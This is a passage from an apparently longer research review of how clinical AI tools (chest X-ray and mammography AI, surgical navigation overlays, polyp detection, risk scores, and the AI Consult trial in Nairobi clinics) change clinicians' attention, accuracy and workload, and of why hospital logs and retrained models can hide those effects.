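The most detailed evidence comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who used the cases of 324 past patients with chest X-rays. Participants estimated the probability of each abnormality, sometimes with the AI's probabilities and sometimes without. The study also varied whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. The researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists, since many of the conditions have no definitive test.

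The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its output reduced the average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's output made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. It made them less accurate when the AI's prediction was uncertain, or when they had been confident without it that no abnormality was present.

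To explain this pattern, the researchers estimated how radiologists combine the two sources of information. Their model uses odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

The likelihood ratio expresses how strongly the AI's output favours disease over no disease. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own (d), and would leave out of the ratio anything they had already taken into account. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own, with estimates of 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d.

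Suppose that 20% of patients have the condition, the radiologist's own estimate is 30% and the AI's is 80%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would end at about 49%. If the two sources of evidence were independent and both weights were 1, the combined estimate would be 87%. The correct figure for an X-ray is probably lower, because the radiologist and the AI are looking at the same image and may be reacting to the same shadow.

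The radiologists in the experiment behaved as though their own opinions and the AI's were independent, a mistake that Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. This explains how the AI could make them less accurate. If they had only given the AI's opinion too little weight, they would have moved slightly in the right direction and still benefited. Instead, when the AI put the probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, whereas the model of correct reasoning would have lowered them.

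The researchers could estimate these weights only from radiologists who read the same patients both with and without AI. The experiment used an algorithm published in 2019, and radiologists might give more weight to a better or more familiar system. But the underweighting does not seem limited to these radiologists. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analysed their data alongside a separate experiment, found that participants in both experiments kept relying on their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

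Hospital data suggest the same effect. DOTmed, a trade publication, reports on a Stockholm screening trial in which an AI and two radiologists read mammograms from about 55,000 women. Clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. They recalled 38.6% when the AI and one radiologist agreed, and 57.2% when the two radiologists agreed. DOTmed says the AI nevertheless identified cancer at a higher rate. Some of the rejected flags were presumably correct, but the recall rates alone do not show how many.

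Physicians may also leave out useful parts of longer advice. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, had 250 physicians write treatment plans for difficult cases. Physicians scored 53.4 out of 100 unaided and 66.3 with an AI system, based on how fully their plans met requirements set by experts. The system's own plans scored about 19 points higher than those of physicians who used it. Part of this difference could arise because physicians considered some requirements without writing them in the plan. Some of the paper's authors worked for the company that developed the system.

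Clinicians can give AI too little weight and still follow it into error. Suppose a radiologist gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.4 and reports disease when their final estimate is above 45%. If their own estimate is 30% and the AI wrongly gives 80%, they will end at 50% and report a disease that is not there. If their own estimate is 10% and the AI correctly gives 80%, they will end at 38% and miss a disease that is present. The right weight depends on how often the AI is correct, which an experiment sets artificially when it makes 30% of the advice wrong. So even if clinicians often follow planted errors, this does not show that they rely on AI too much in ordinary work.

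### Do explanations help?

An explanation might help clinicians reject bad advice by showing them what the AI based it on. In Pesapane's experiment, the radiologists read the mammograms again with heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the areas that most affected the AI's output. AuntMinnieEurope reports that they then followed wrong advice in 17.8% of cases when it came first and 17.2% when it came second, about half the earlier rates. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following it were 44% and 39% lower, a smaller improvement than the raw rates suggest.

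The heatmap session came last, so some of the improvement could have come from growing familiarity with the AI and its mistakes. Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

The intensive care experiment provides less evidence that explanations help. Nagendran and colleagues showed physicians four types of explanation beside each recommendation, including the patient data that had mattered most and similar past cases. Physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe ones, but nearly all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. They made 94 fixations on each explanation in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference the experiment was too small to distinguish from chance. The explanations were identical in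 safe and unsafe cases, so physicians could not have recognised bad advice from a flaw in its explanation. Physicians' ratings of how useful each explanation was also did not match how much they had looked at it.

Displaying the probability of each AI output, as Dratsch suggested in comments published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), may not be a sufficient safeguard. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues saw these probabilities and received instructions on the algorithm and 50 example cases, but they still became less accurate when the AI was uncertain.

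## How live guidance in surgery and endoscopy affects what is noticed

Surgeons and endoscopists watch live video while steering an instrument, and live guidance adds marks to that video. In several experiments, surgical guidance made people more accurate at reaching a target but less likely to notice other things in the same view. In colonoscopy, boxes marking polyps lead endoscopists to look at them sooner, but one study suggests that endoscopists who regularly use the boxes may find less when the software is off.

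### How the guidance works

Surgical navigation shows surgeons where an instrument is in relation to anatomy they cannot see directly. Avrumova and Lebl (2023), in *Augmented reality for minimally invasive spinal surgery*, describe a robot-assisted version for putting screws into the spine. The team loads a CT scan into planning software and chooses the size, entry point and path of each screw. They then fix a reference clamp to the bone and take X-ray images, which the software lines up with the plan. This step, called registration, matches the scan to the patient's position on the operating table. Cameras follow the instruments, and the software draws them on the scan.

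Guidance can appear on a separate monitor or as an overlay on the surgeon's view (augmented reality). In systems that track instruments with cameras, surgeons can lose the guidance if something blocks the cameras' view.

None of these steps requires machine learning, and the classic experiments on navigation tested overlays rather than AI. The experiments are still useful evidence about how graphics on a live view affect attention. But AI software that recognises anatomy could also outline the wrong structure, and the experiments did not test how surgeons respond to that error.

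Polyp detection systems use a neural network, trained on large sets of labelled colonoscopy images, to check live video for polyps, which are growths on the lining of the bowel. One commercial system, Fujifilm's CAD EYE, processes 60 images per second, according to *Comparison of the Ability of Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Systems and Endoscopists*. The endoscopist switches it on with a button on the handle of the endoscope. When the system draws a box, it also plays a sound and lights up a guide on the screen in the polyp's direction, according to *Evaluation of novel LCI CAD EYE system for real time detection*.

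The software can only mark what the camera shows. If the endoscopist does not look behind a fold in the bowel, no box will appear for a polyp hidden there.

### What people miss with surgical guidance

In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013) tested 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees as they steered an endoscope to a target in a cadaver model. For 15 of them, the display outlined hidden structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves. The other 17 had an ordinary view. The model also contained a loose screw and a displaced optic nerve that hung into the sinus, where a surgeon could damage it.

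Hults and colleagues report that 12 of the 17 people with the ordinary view noticed at least one of the two, compared with 1 of the 15 with the overlay. The overlay group steered more accurately. Aviation research has similarly found that pilots who used head-mounted displays kept closer to their flight path but missed more critical, unexpected events.

Hults and colleagues also describe three later experiments. In 2014, Dixon's team repeated the test with 50 people, giving all of them guidance either as an overlay or on a second screen. Marcus and colleagues asked 50 medical students and junior doctors, who had never used an endoscope, to find a bulging artery in a model head that also contained a surgical clip. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues showed 73 surgeons and trainees a video of an operation with a swab visible at the edge of the picture and a suture in the centre.

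| Experiment | Unexpected object | Noticed without an overlay | Noticed with an overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, 2013 | Screw or displaced optic nerve | 12 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| Dixon's team, 2014 | Screw | 15 of 25 (guidance on a second screen) | 8 of 25 |
| Marcus and colleagues | Surgical clip | 9 of 10 (no guidance), 4 of 10 (guidance on a separate screen) | 2, 4 and 4 of 10 (three types of overlay) |
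| Hughes-Hallett and colleagues | Swab at the edge of the picture | 7 of 24 | 12 of 49 |

Almost nobody noticed the displaced nerve in the 2014 experiment, whichever display they used. Hults and colleagues suggest that the nerve stood out less than in the earlier model.

### How strong the surgical evidence is

Three of these four experiments used two unexpected objects at once. This does not meet Hults and colleagues' criteria for inattentional blindness, because someone who has spotted one strange object may start looking for others. The problem affects the separate figures for the screw and the nerve more than the main result from 2013, because a person counts as having noticed at least one object as soon as they see the first, before they have reason to expect another.

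The scoring is a more serious problem, because the paper did not specify which answer was the main measure. After the 2013 task, the researchers asked four increasingly specific questions, from whether the person had noticed anything unusual to whether they had noticed a screw. Only 4 of the 32 participants reported anything unusual, but 13 said they had noticed at least one of the objects when asked specifically. Some people may have said yes because the question suggested it, but this would have affected both groups and could hardly explain a difference as large as 12 of 17 against 1 of 15. Nobody asks the surgeon about a particular screw in a real operation, so the count of 4 may be closer to what would happen in practice.

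The groups were also too small to show whether experienced surgeons are better protected than trainees, or whether one type of overlay is safer than another. In Marcus and colleagues' experiment, even the difference between 9 of 10 and 4 of 10 would arise by chance about 6% of the time if guidance had no effect. Combining all the groups that had guidance gives 14 of 40 against 9 of 10, a difference that would arise by chance much less often.

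### Overlay, guidance or workload

If overlays cause misses by covering or cluttering the view, moving the guidance to a separate screen should help. *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery*, a review of surgical headsets, suggests placing guidance near the surgical view rather than over it, because overlays can distract even when they line up perfectly with the patient. The 2014 experiment gives this idea some support, but in Marcus and colleagues' study, people with guidance on a separate screen missed the clip as often as those with two of the three overlays. Having guidance to follow may have taken up their attention, wherever it was displayed.

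Avrumova and Lebl favour overlays because surgeons who use a separate monitor must keep looking away from the patient. They cite an experiment in which people using augmented reality kept their attention on the guidance images 90% to 95% of the time, while people using other systems divided theirs almost equally between the patient and the monitor. This may help surgeons place screws accurately. But surgeons who look at a patient through an overlay may attend mainly to the overlay, just as the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla were attending to lung nodules.

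Hughes-Hallett and colleagues attribute the earlier results to workload, arguing that people using the overlay in Dixon's experiments had the extra work of keeping the tracked probe in view of the camera. In Hughes-Hallett's experiment, the overlay made no substantial difference to what viewers noticed, but their task did. Of the 39 viewers who counted the movements of two surgical instruments, 3 noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. About 90% of both groups noticed the suture in the centre.

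Workload is a plausible explanation, but this experiment is a weak test of what overlays do in surgery. The participants were watching a video and did not need the overlay for anything, so they had much less reason to concentrate on it than a surgeon relying on an outline to avoid an artery.

The benefits of navigation are also easier to measure than its costs. Avrumova and Lebl report that surgeons using one augmented reality system placed 96% of 124 spinal screws accurately. An object that a surgeon fails to notice produces no such figure unless somebody finds it later. Hults and colleagues describe a patient in whom a 15 cm piece of catheter remained for 12 years, despite several chances to spot it on X-rays and CT scans. (The case did not involve an overlay.)

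### Boxes on live colonoscopy video

Marks on live video can quickly draw a person's gaze, whether a human or a computer makes them. *Telestration with augmented reality improves surgical performance through gaze guidance* reports an experiment in which surgical trainees looked at targets sooner when a trainer marked them on the screen than when the trainer only gave spoken instructions.

Polyp detection software has a similar effect. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* (Sivananthan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) reviews three experiments in which people watched recorded colonoscopies with and without boxes marking suspected polyps. In one, ten endoscopists took an average of 0.69 seconds to look at a lesion with boxes and 0.85 seconds without. In another, nine trainees looked at 93% of polyps when researchers had drawn a box round every one, and at 81% without boxes. In the third, which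 used a commercial system and included its false alarms, viewers' eyes travelled about 6.5% less distance across the screen with boxes, and about 10.6% less in videos with false alarms.

Shorter eye movements can accompany successful searches, so they do not necessarily mean that people searched less. Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues (2025), in *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, tracked five experienced endoscopists during 158 real colonoscopies to look for gaze patterns linked to finding adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer. The endoscopists' eyes moved an average of 29.9 pixels every 30 milliseconds in colonoscopies where they found an adenoma and 33.3 pixels where they did not. The study did not compare colonoscopies with and without AI.

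Where endoscopists look may matter more than how far their eyes travel. In the same colonoscopies, they spent 13.7% of the time looking at the bottom edge of the screen when they found an adenoma and 9.6% when they did not. Most studies that Sivananthan and colleagues review also link looking at the edges with better detection or more experience, although a small study from 2010 found the opposite. The distance that viewers' eyes travelled cannot show whether boxes led them to neglect the edges.

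People can look at a polyp without recognising it, as with nodules on chest X-rays. Ahmad, Mazomenos and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps*, asked seven trainees and four medical students to search still images containing 25 subtle polyps, without AI. They had looked at 65.6% of the polyps they failed to mark. The trainees who looked at 93% of polyps with boxes may therefore have recognised fewer than that, although a box also marks the spot as suspicious.

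This second effect can be harmful when the box is wrong. Ahmad and colleagues tested an AI system on videos of 39 subtle polyps. It detected 79.5% of them, while the trainees detected 30.0%, but it also marked about three in ten of the frames that contained no polyp. They cite an earlier experiment in which detection software led people to misinterpret normal bowel lining more often.

No one in the experiments with boxes steered an endoscope, so the results do not show whether boxes change how fast endoscopists withdraw it or how carefully they look behind folds.

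### Colonoscopies with the software off

Regular use of the software may change how endoscopists search when they work without it. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Sivananthan and colleagues cite research linking each one-percentage-point rise in this rate to a 3% lower risk of colorectal cancer.

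Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after it arrived, while endoscopists were getting used to it.

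The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

When the software was on, the detection rate was 25.3% (186 of 734). The software therefore appears to have raised detection by 2.9 points compared with days when it was off, but to have lowered it by 3.1 points compared with the months before it arrived. The second difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI, because endoscopists used to AI may perform worse in the group without it. They cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1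 points. Ishibashi and colleagues cite a more recent analysis that included results from routine practice and found no improvement.

The low rate with AI also supports a less worrying explanation, that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas. Detection would then have fallen whether the software was on or off. The mix of patients probably did change somewhat. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients in the main comparison had been referred.

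Other details make the result less certain. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). The researchers had no data on how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the endoscope, which might have shown whether they had become less thorough. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautions against concluding that AI alone caused a loss of skill.

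Even if the software caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced endoscopists would be unlikely to change much in a few months, though they use this to rule out an unrelated decline over time. A change in effort seems more likely, and they suggest that endoscopists may have become less focused and less motivated when working without the software. They also cite an experiment on mammograms in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. If effort is the problem, it might recover faster than a lost skill would.

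Other researchers are more optimistic. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes the study as a reassuring signal. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would work for one period with AI and another without it, in random order.

### Why the patient's record shows nothing

Suppose a man has a colonoscopy on a day when the software is off. The endoscopist misses an adenoma that they would have found before the hospital bought the software, because they have since become less watchful. Since the software did not run, an inference log would have no entry for this patient, a video of the procedure would show no boxes even if the hospital's recordings preserved overlays, and a note stating that the endoscopist worked without AI would be accurate.

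Comparing D(1) with D(0), the decisions with and without the output, would also hide the harm. Before the hospital bought the software, the endoscopist would have found the adenoma unaided, so D(0) would have been 1, but now it is 0. If the software had been on and had led the endoscopist to the adenoma, D(1) and the influence would both have been 1, and the software would have been credited with a finding that the endoscopist could once have made alone.

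A hospital could only detect the effect across many patients, and even then it would be difficult to detect in a single endoscopist. The 19 endoscopists in the Polish study performed an average of about 42 colonoscopies each without AI in the first period and 34 in the second. With so few procedures, the change in one endoscopist's detection rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the hospital could not distinguish a six-point fall from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, it would need about 800 colonoscopies by that endoscopist in each period. It would also need to know when the endoscopist began using the software, and a patient's chart has no obvious place for that date.

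## How risk scores, alerts and queue order direct attention between patients

Risk scores influence clinicians with many patients when they are deciding whom to see first. AI marks on radiology and endoscopy images act later, when the clinician already has a patient's images in front of them. In a large study in Kenyan clinics, clinicians who received AI alerts made fewer errors but spent about a quarter longer on each visit. A score that changes treatment also changes patients' outcomes, so a hospital's own data can mislead it about whether the score is accurate or useful.

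### From patient data to a coloured number

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when beds were short, a New York hospital system built a score to find patients who could safely go home (Razavian, Major and colleagues, 2020, *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients*). The score estimated the chance that a patient would get through the next 96 hours without an adverse event, such as death, intensive care, significant oxygen support or a return to hospital after discharge.

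Every 30 minutes, the software took each patient's latest vital signs, blood results and oxygen support from the EHR. It used logistic regression, which multiplied each value by a fixed weight and converted the sum into a probability. If a value was missing, clinicians saw a "Missing Data" label instead of a score.

The developers then made the score green for patients with a probability above 0.817, orange for those between 0.583 and 0.817, and red for the rest. To avoid confusing clinicians, the display subtracted the probability from 1 and multiplied the result by 100, so that a low number meant low risk. A patient with a probability of 0.82 would appear as a green 18, and a patient with 0.81 as an orange 19. The difference in risk is trivial, but a doctor looking for someone to send home would probably start with the green patient.

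The score appeared as a coloured oval in a column of the clinician's patient list, without interrupting their work. In ten days of live testing, the system made 109,913 predictions for 445 patients. Of the green predictions, 93.3% were followed by 96 hours without an adverse event. This shows that the score was accurate, but it doesn't show whether any doctor discharged a patient sooner because of it. The hospitals had started a randomised trial to find out.

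### Alerts, columns and reordered queues

An interrupting alert appears over whatever the clinician is doing and usually needs a response. It leaves a record that an investigator can connect to a particular patient, but clinicians can only handle a limited number of alerts. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used to warn of sepsis. The model produced alerts in 18% of hospital stays and still missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

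An alert threshold can also affect patients below it. *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* notes that nurses may feel pressure not to call for help when a patient has not reached the threshold. It suggests ranking patients by risk, which would also bring attention to some of those just below the threshold.

A passive column like the one in New York ranks patients this way, but clinicians do not have to acknowledge it. Suppose a doctor starts the morning with two patients marked red and twelve marked green, sees the red ones first, and reaches one of the green ones two hours later than usual. That patient's chart may contain a low score, but it will not contain an alert, a response or a decision to delay the visit.

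Radiology software can change the order in which clinicians read scans by moving suspected emergencies to the top of the queue. If every scan takes t minutes to read, the scan in position k waits (k − 1) × t minutes. Moving it to the front eliminates that wait, but each of the k − 1 scans it overtakes waits t minutes longer, so the total waiting time stays the same.

In a made-up queue of 20 scans, each scan takes six minutes to read. The software flags the scans in positions 12, 15, 18 and 20 and moves them to the front. Their average wait falls from 91.5 minutes to 9, while the other 16 scans wait an average of about 21 minutes longer. This is a good exchange if the flagged patients have bleeding in the brain and the others have nothing urgent. But if the patient in position 10 also has a bleed that the software missed, that patient drops to position 14 and waits 78 minutes instead of 54.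 The patient will drop further if flagged scans keep arriving.

A study that reported only how much sooner radiologists read the flagged scans would miss the delay for unflagged patients. To measure that delay, researchers would also need the waiting times of unflagged patients, particularly those who turned out to have an emergency.

The delay also complicates the definition of influence as D(1) − D(0). The patient in position 10 waited longer because of the software's output for four other people, though its output for this patient may have been the same as on any other day. An investigator who looked only at this patient's scan, AI result and report would find nothing to explain the extra 24 minutes.

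### AI alerts in Nairobi clinics

The evidence on alerts that interrupt clinicians is much more detailed. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested a tool called AI Consult in 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care there. An earlier version gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

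The new version ran automatically each time a clinician finished one of five parts of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. It sent the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. If the model flagged no concerns, the clinician saw a green tick. Moderate concerns produced a yellow bell, which the clinician could open or ignore. Serious concerns produced a red pop-up, which the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, though they could then leave their decision unchanged.

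The first design had no green tick. In testing, clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case a warning was still coming, so the developers added the tick to reassure them. Even so, physicians who later reviewed the notes found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the diagnosis ended on green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the treatment ended on green.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. The comparison covered 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 clinicians without it. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in the background and logged the alerts it would have shown.

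A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool or the study, reviewed notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The main analysis used visits from 1 March onwards, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool. Korom and colleagues report the relative fall in the error rate and the number of visits needed to avoid one error, which together give the approximate rates. For diagnosis, one error avoided in every 18.1 visits is a fall of 5.5 percentage points. Since this was a 16% reduction, the rate without the tool must have been about 35%.

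| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | about 28% | about 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Tests | about 35% | about 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

Some of this improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The reviewers saw only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with the tool wrote more. By the end of the study, their median note was about 600 characters long, compared with 490 for clinicians without it. A clinician who asked about a symptom but did not write down the answer could appear to have made an error. This would affect the history most, which is also where errors fell furthest. Two physicians reviewing the same visit agreed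 on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than expected by chance.

Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients treated by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

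Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. The two groups spent similar time on visits in which the AI ran only a few times, and the gap widened as the number of runs increased, so the extra time probably went into responding to alerts. Over eight hours of seeing patients without a break, this would mean about 29 patients instead of 37. The actual difference in workload was smaller, with a median of 395 visits per clinician over the study with the tool and 428 without. Still, in a busy clinic, some of the time an alert adds to one visit must come from time for patients who are waiting.

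### How clinicians responded to the alerts

Clinicians with the tool initially seemed to take little notice of it. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one red result remaining, which at first was 35–40% in both groups, even though only one group could see the alerts. A red result could remain because the clinician had not seen the alert, had not read it or had disagreed with it.

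Penda then began coaching clinicians and telling each one how they ranked against their colleagues in resolving red alerts. It also fixed delays in the alerts. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The alerts' influence therefore depended heavily on what managers did, and another clinic could install the same software and see much less effect.

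An infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after a visit to a clinician who had AI Consult, possibly because the software failed to display its alerts. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. But the software did not always display red alerts and did not yet track acknowledgements, so Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. The study's safety reports contain no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

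Clinicians with the tool also came to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits in which the first AI result for any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's share stayed between 45% and 50%. Penda revised the model's instructions during the first month, but this is unlikely to explain the difference because the same software checked both groups' notes.

Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also, or instead, have learned what to write to avoid alerts, since the software had access only to their notes. In either case, the tool was influencing them before any alert appeared, much as polyp detection software may affect endoscopists on days when it is off. The log of such a visit would show only green results, just as it would if the software had made no difference.

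The comparison between the groups may understate this influence. One clinician reported that better notes by the tool's users had a "ripple effect" on colleagues who did not have it.

### When a successful alert looks inaccurate

Alerts that prevent harm can look like false alarms. Suppose a hospital's software flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors respond to the flags, and their treatment prevents half of these deteriorations, so the hospital's data will show only 150. The alert's precision, the share of flagged patients who have the predicted outcome, will appear to be 15%, even though 30% would have deteriorated without treatment.

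In general, if p is the share of flagged patients who would deteriorate untreated and e is the share of those deteriorations that the response prevents:

Apparent precision = p × (1 − e)

A perfect response would make e equal to 1 and reduce the apparent precision to zero. The 150 patients who benefited would look exactly like the 700 who were never going to deteriorate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the blood pressure holds, the model will seem to have overestimated the risk.

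In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) point out that the better a model and the treatment it prompts work, the faster the model will appear to get worse. They warn that retraining the model on recent data is not always the best remedy.

For example, suppose the same made-up hospital issues alerts for patients with a predicted risk above 20%. The original model gives the flagged patients a risk of 30%, so doctors treat them early and only 15% deteriorate. A model retrained on these results will give similar patients a risk of 15% and issue no alert. If doctors were treating such patients early only because of the alert, the share who deteriorate will return to 30%. The new model would accurately describe patients who have had an alert, but the hospital would be using it to decide who should get one.

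Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this problem in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems. They varied how often clinicians acted on the predictions and how well the treatment worked. After one round of retraining, a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity. They kept its sensitivity at 90%, so the retrained model would have caught the same share of deaths but raised more false alarms.

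Using one model can also make another perform worse. In a second simulation, described in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the hospital first used a model that predicted acute kidney injury and then built a new model to predict death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity before any clinician had used it, because using the kidney model had changed which patients died and therefore the data used to build the new model. These losses depend on what the researchers assumed about clinicians and treatments, so they do not show how much any real hospital's models have deteriorated.

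In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track the people whom machine learning predictions affect, so that developers can account for the effect of earlier predictions when they retrain a model. A hospital can record that a prediction was on a doctor's screen, but not whether it affected the patient, because that depends on what would have happened without it. If developers instead left out every patient whose doctor saw an alert, they would lose most of the high-risk patients the model needs to learn from.

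### Predictions that come true because of the response

A model can also look more accurate because acting on its predictions harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy, though they would have benefited from it because fast-growing tumours respond better.

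With invented numbers for 200 patients, half with each type of tumour, the result might look like this:

| Policy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

The AUC here is the share of random pairs, each with one survivor and one patient who died, that the model ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. Under the first policy, 60% of survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60% of those who died had fast-growing ones. The model therefore ranks 36% of pairs correctly and ties on 48%, which gives an AUC of 0.60. Under the second policy, it ranks 50% correctly and ties on about 42%, which gives 0.71. The model appears to have improved even though twenty more people died.

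When doctors give extra treatment to high-risk patients and it works, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the model's AUC falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that researchers should read the disappointing evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model with this in mind. Its AUC of 0.63 may mean that the model worked poorly in a new hospital. But a similar result could occur because clinicians had acted on the scores and helped their patients, in which case withdrawing the model would be a mistake.

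A hospital might instead check calibration, which is whether the outcome occurs as often as the model predicts. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do, so this check would at least reveal that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has made no difference to patients' outcomes, either because it changed no one's treatment or because the changes had no effect. Perfectly stable calibration is therefore a bad sign in a model meant to improve treatment decisions.

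Van Amsterdam and colleagues' proofs cover a simple situation in which the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, and outcomes may change for reasons unrelated to the model. They therefore recommend randomly choosing which caregivers have access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients, as Penda did with AI Consult.

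### Scores that echo clinicians' suspicion

A score can also be accurate without influencing anyone if it mainly reflects what clinicians have already noticed. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. If the model treats that order as a sign of risk, the patient's score will rise and an alert may appear. The doctor then gives antibiotics, as already planned. The chart shows a correct alert followed by the right treatment, but the alert had no influence, because D(1) and D(0) are both 1.

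*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, lists duplicating what clinicians already suspect as one reason an accurate model may fail to help patients. Researchers can test for this by counting only the predictions made before clinicians first act on their suspicion. If the model's accuracy falls sharply, much of its apparent skill came from the clinicians' own judgment.

The New York model shows how large the fall can be. The strongest influence on its score was whether the patient was receiving more oxygen than a simple nasal tube provides. This input had a weight of −7.3, while no other weight exceeded about 1.5 in either direction. Oxygen support is a treatment, so clinicians had already recognised that these patients were seriously ill. In the data that Razavian and colleagues set aside for testing, the model's AUC was 0.95 overall but 0.78 when they excluded predictions for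 patients on significant oxygen support.

Such support also counted as an adverse event, so for these patients the model was partly predicting that a treatment already under way would continue. Razavian and colleagues kept the oxygen input because the model performed worse without it, and because patients who needed that much oxygen were unlikely to be ready to go home. That is reasonable for a score meant to help with discharge. But a sepsis warning is meant to find patients before their doctors become worried, so the same pattern would defeat its purpose.

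Scores of this kind could also draw attention further away from patients nobody is worried about. A patient who has had few tests has fewer chances to have an abnormal result that raises the score. If the model needs a test the patient has not had, there may be no score at all. The patient could then end up near the bottom of a list sorted by risk because nobody was worried enough to order more tests.

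## What the logs capture and what they leave out

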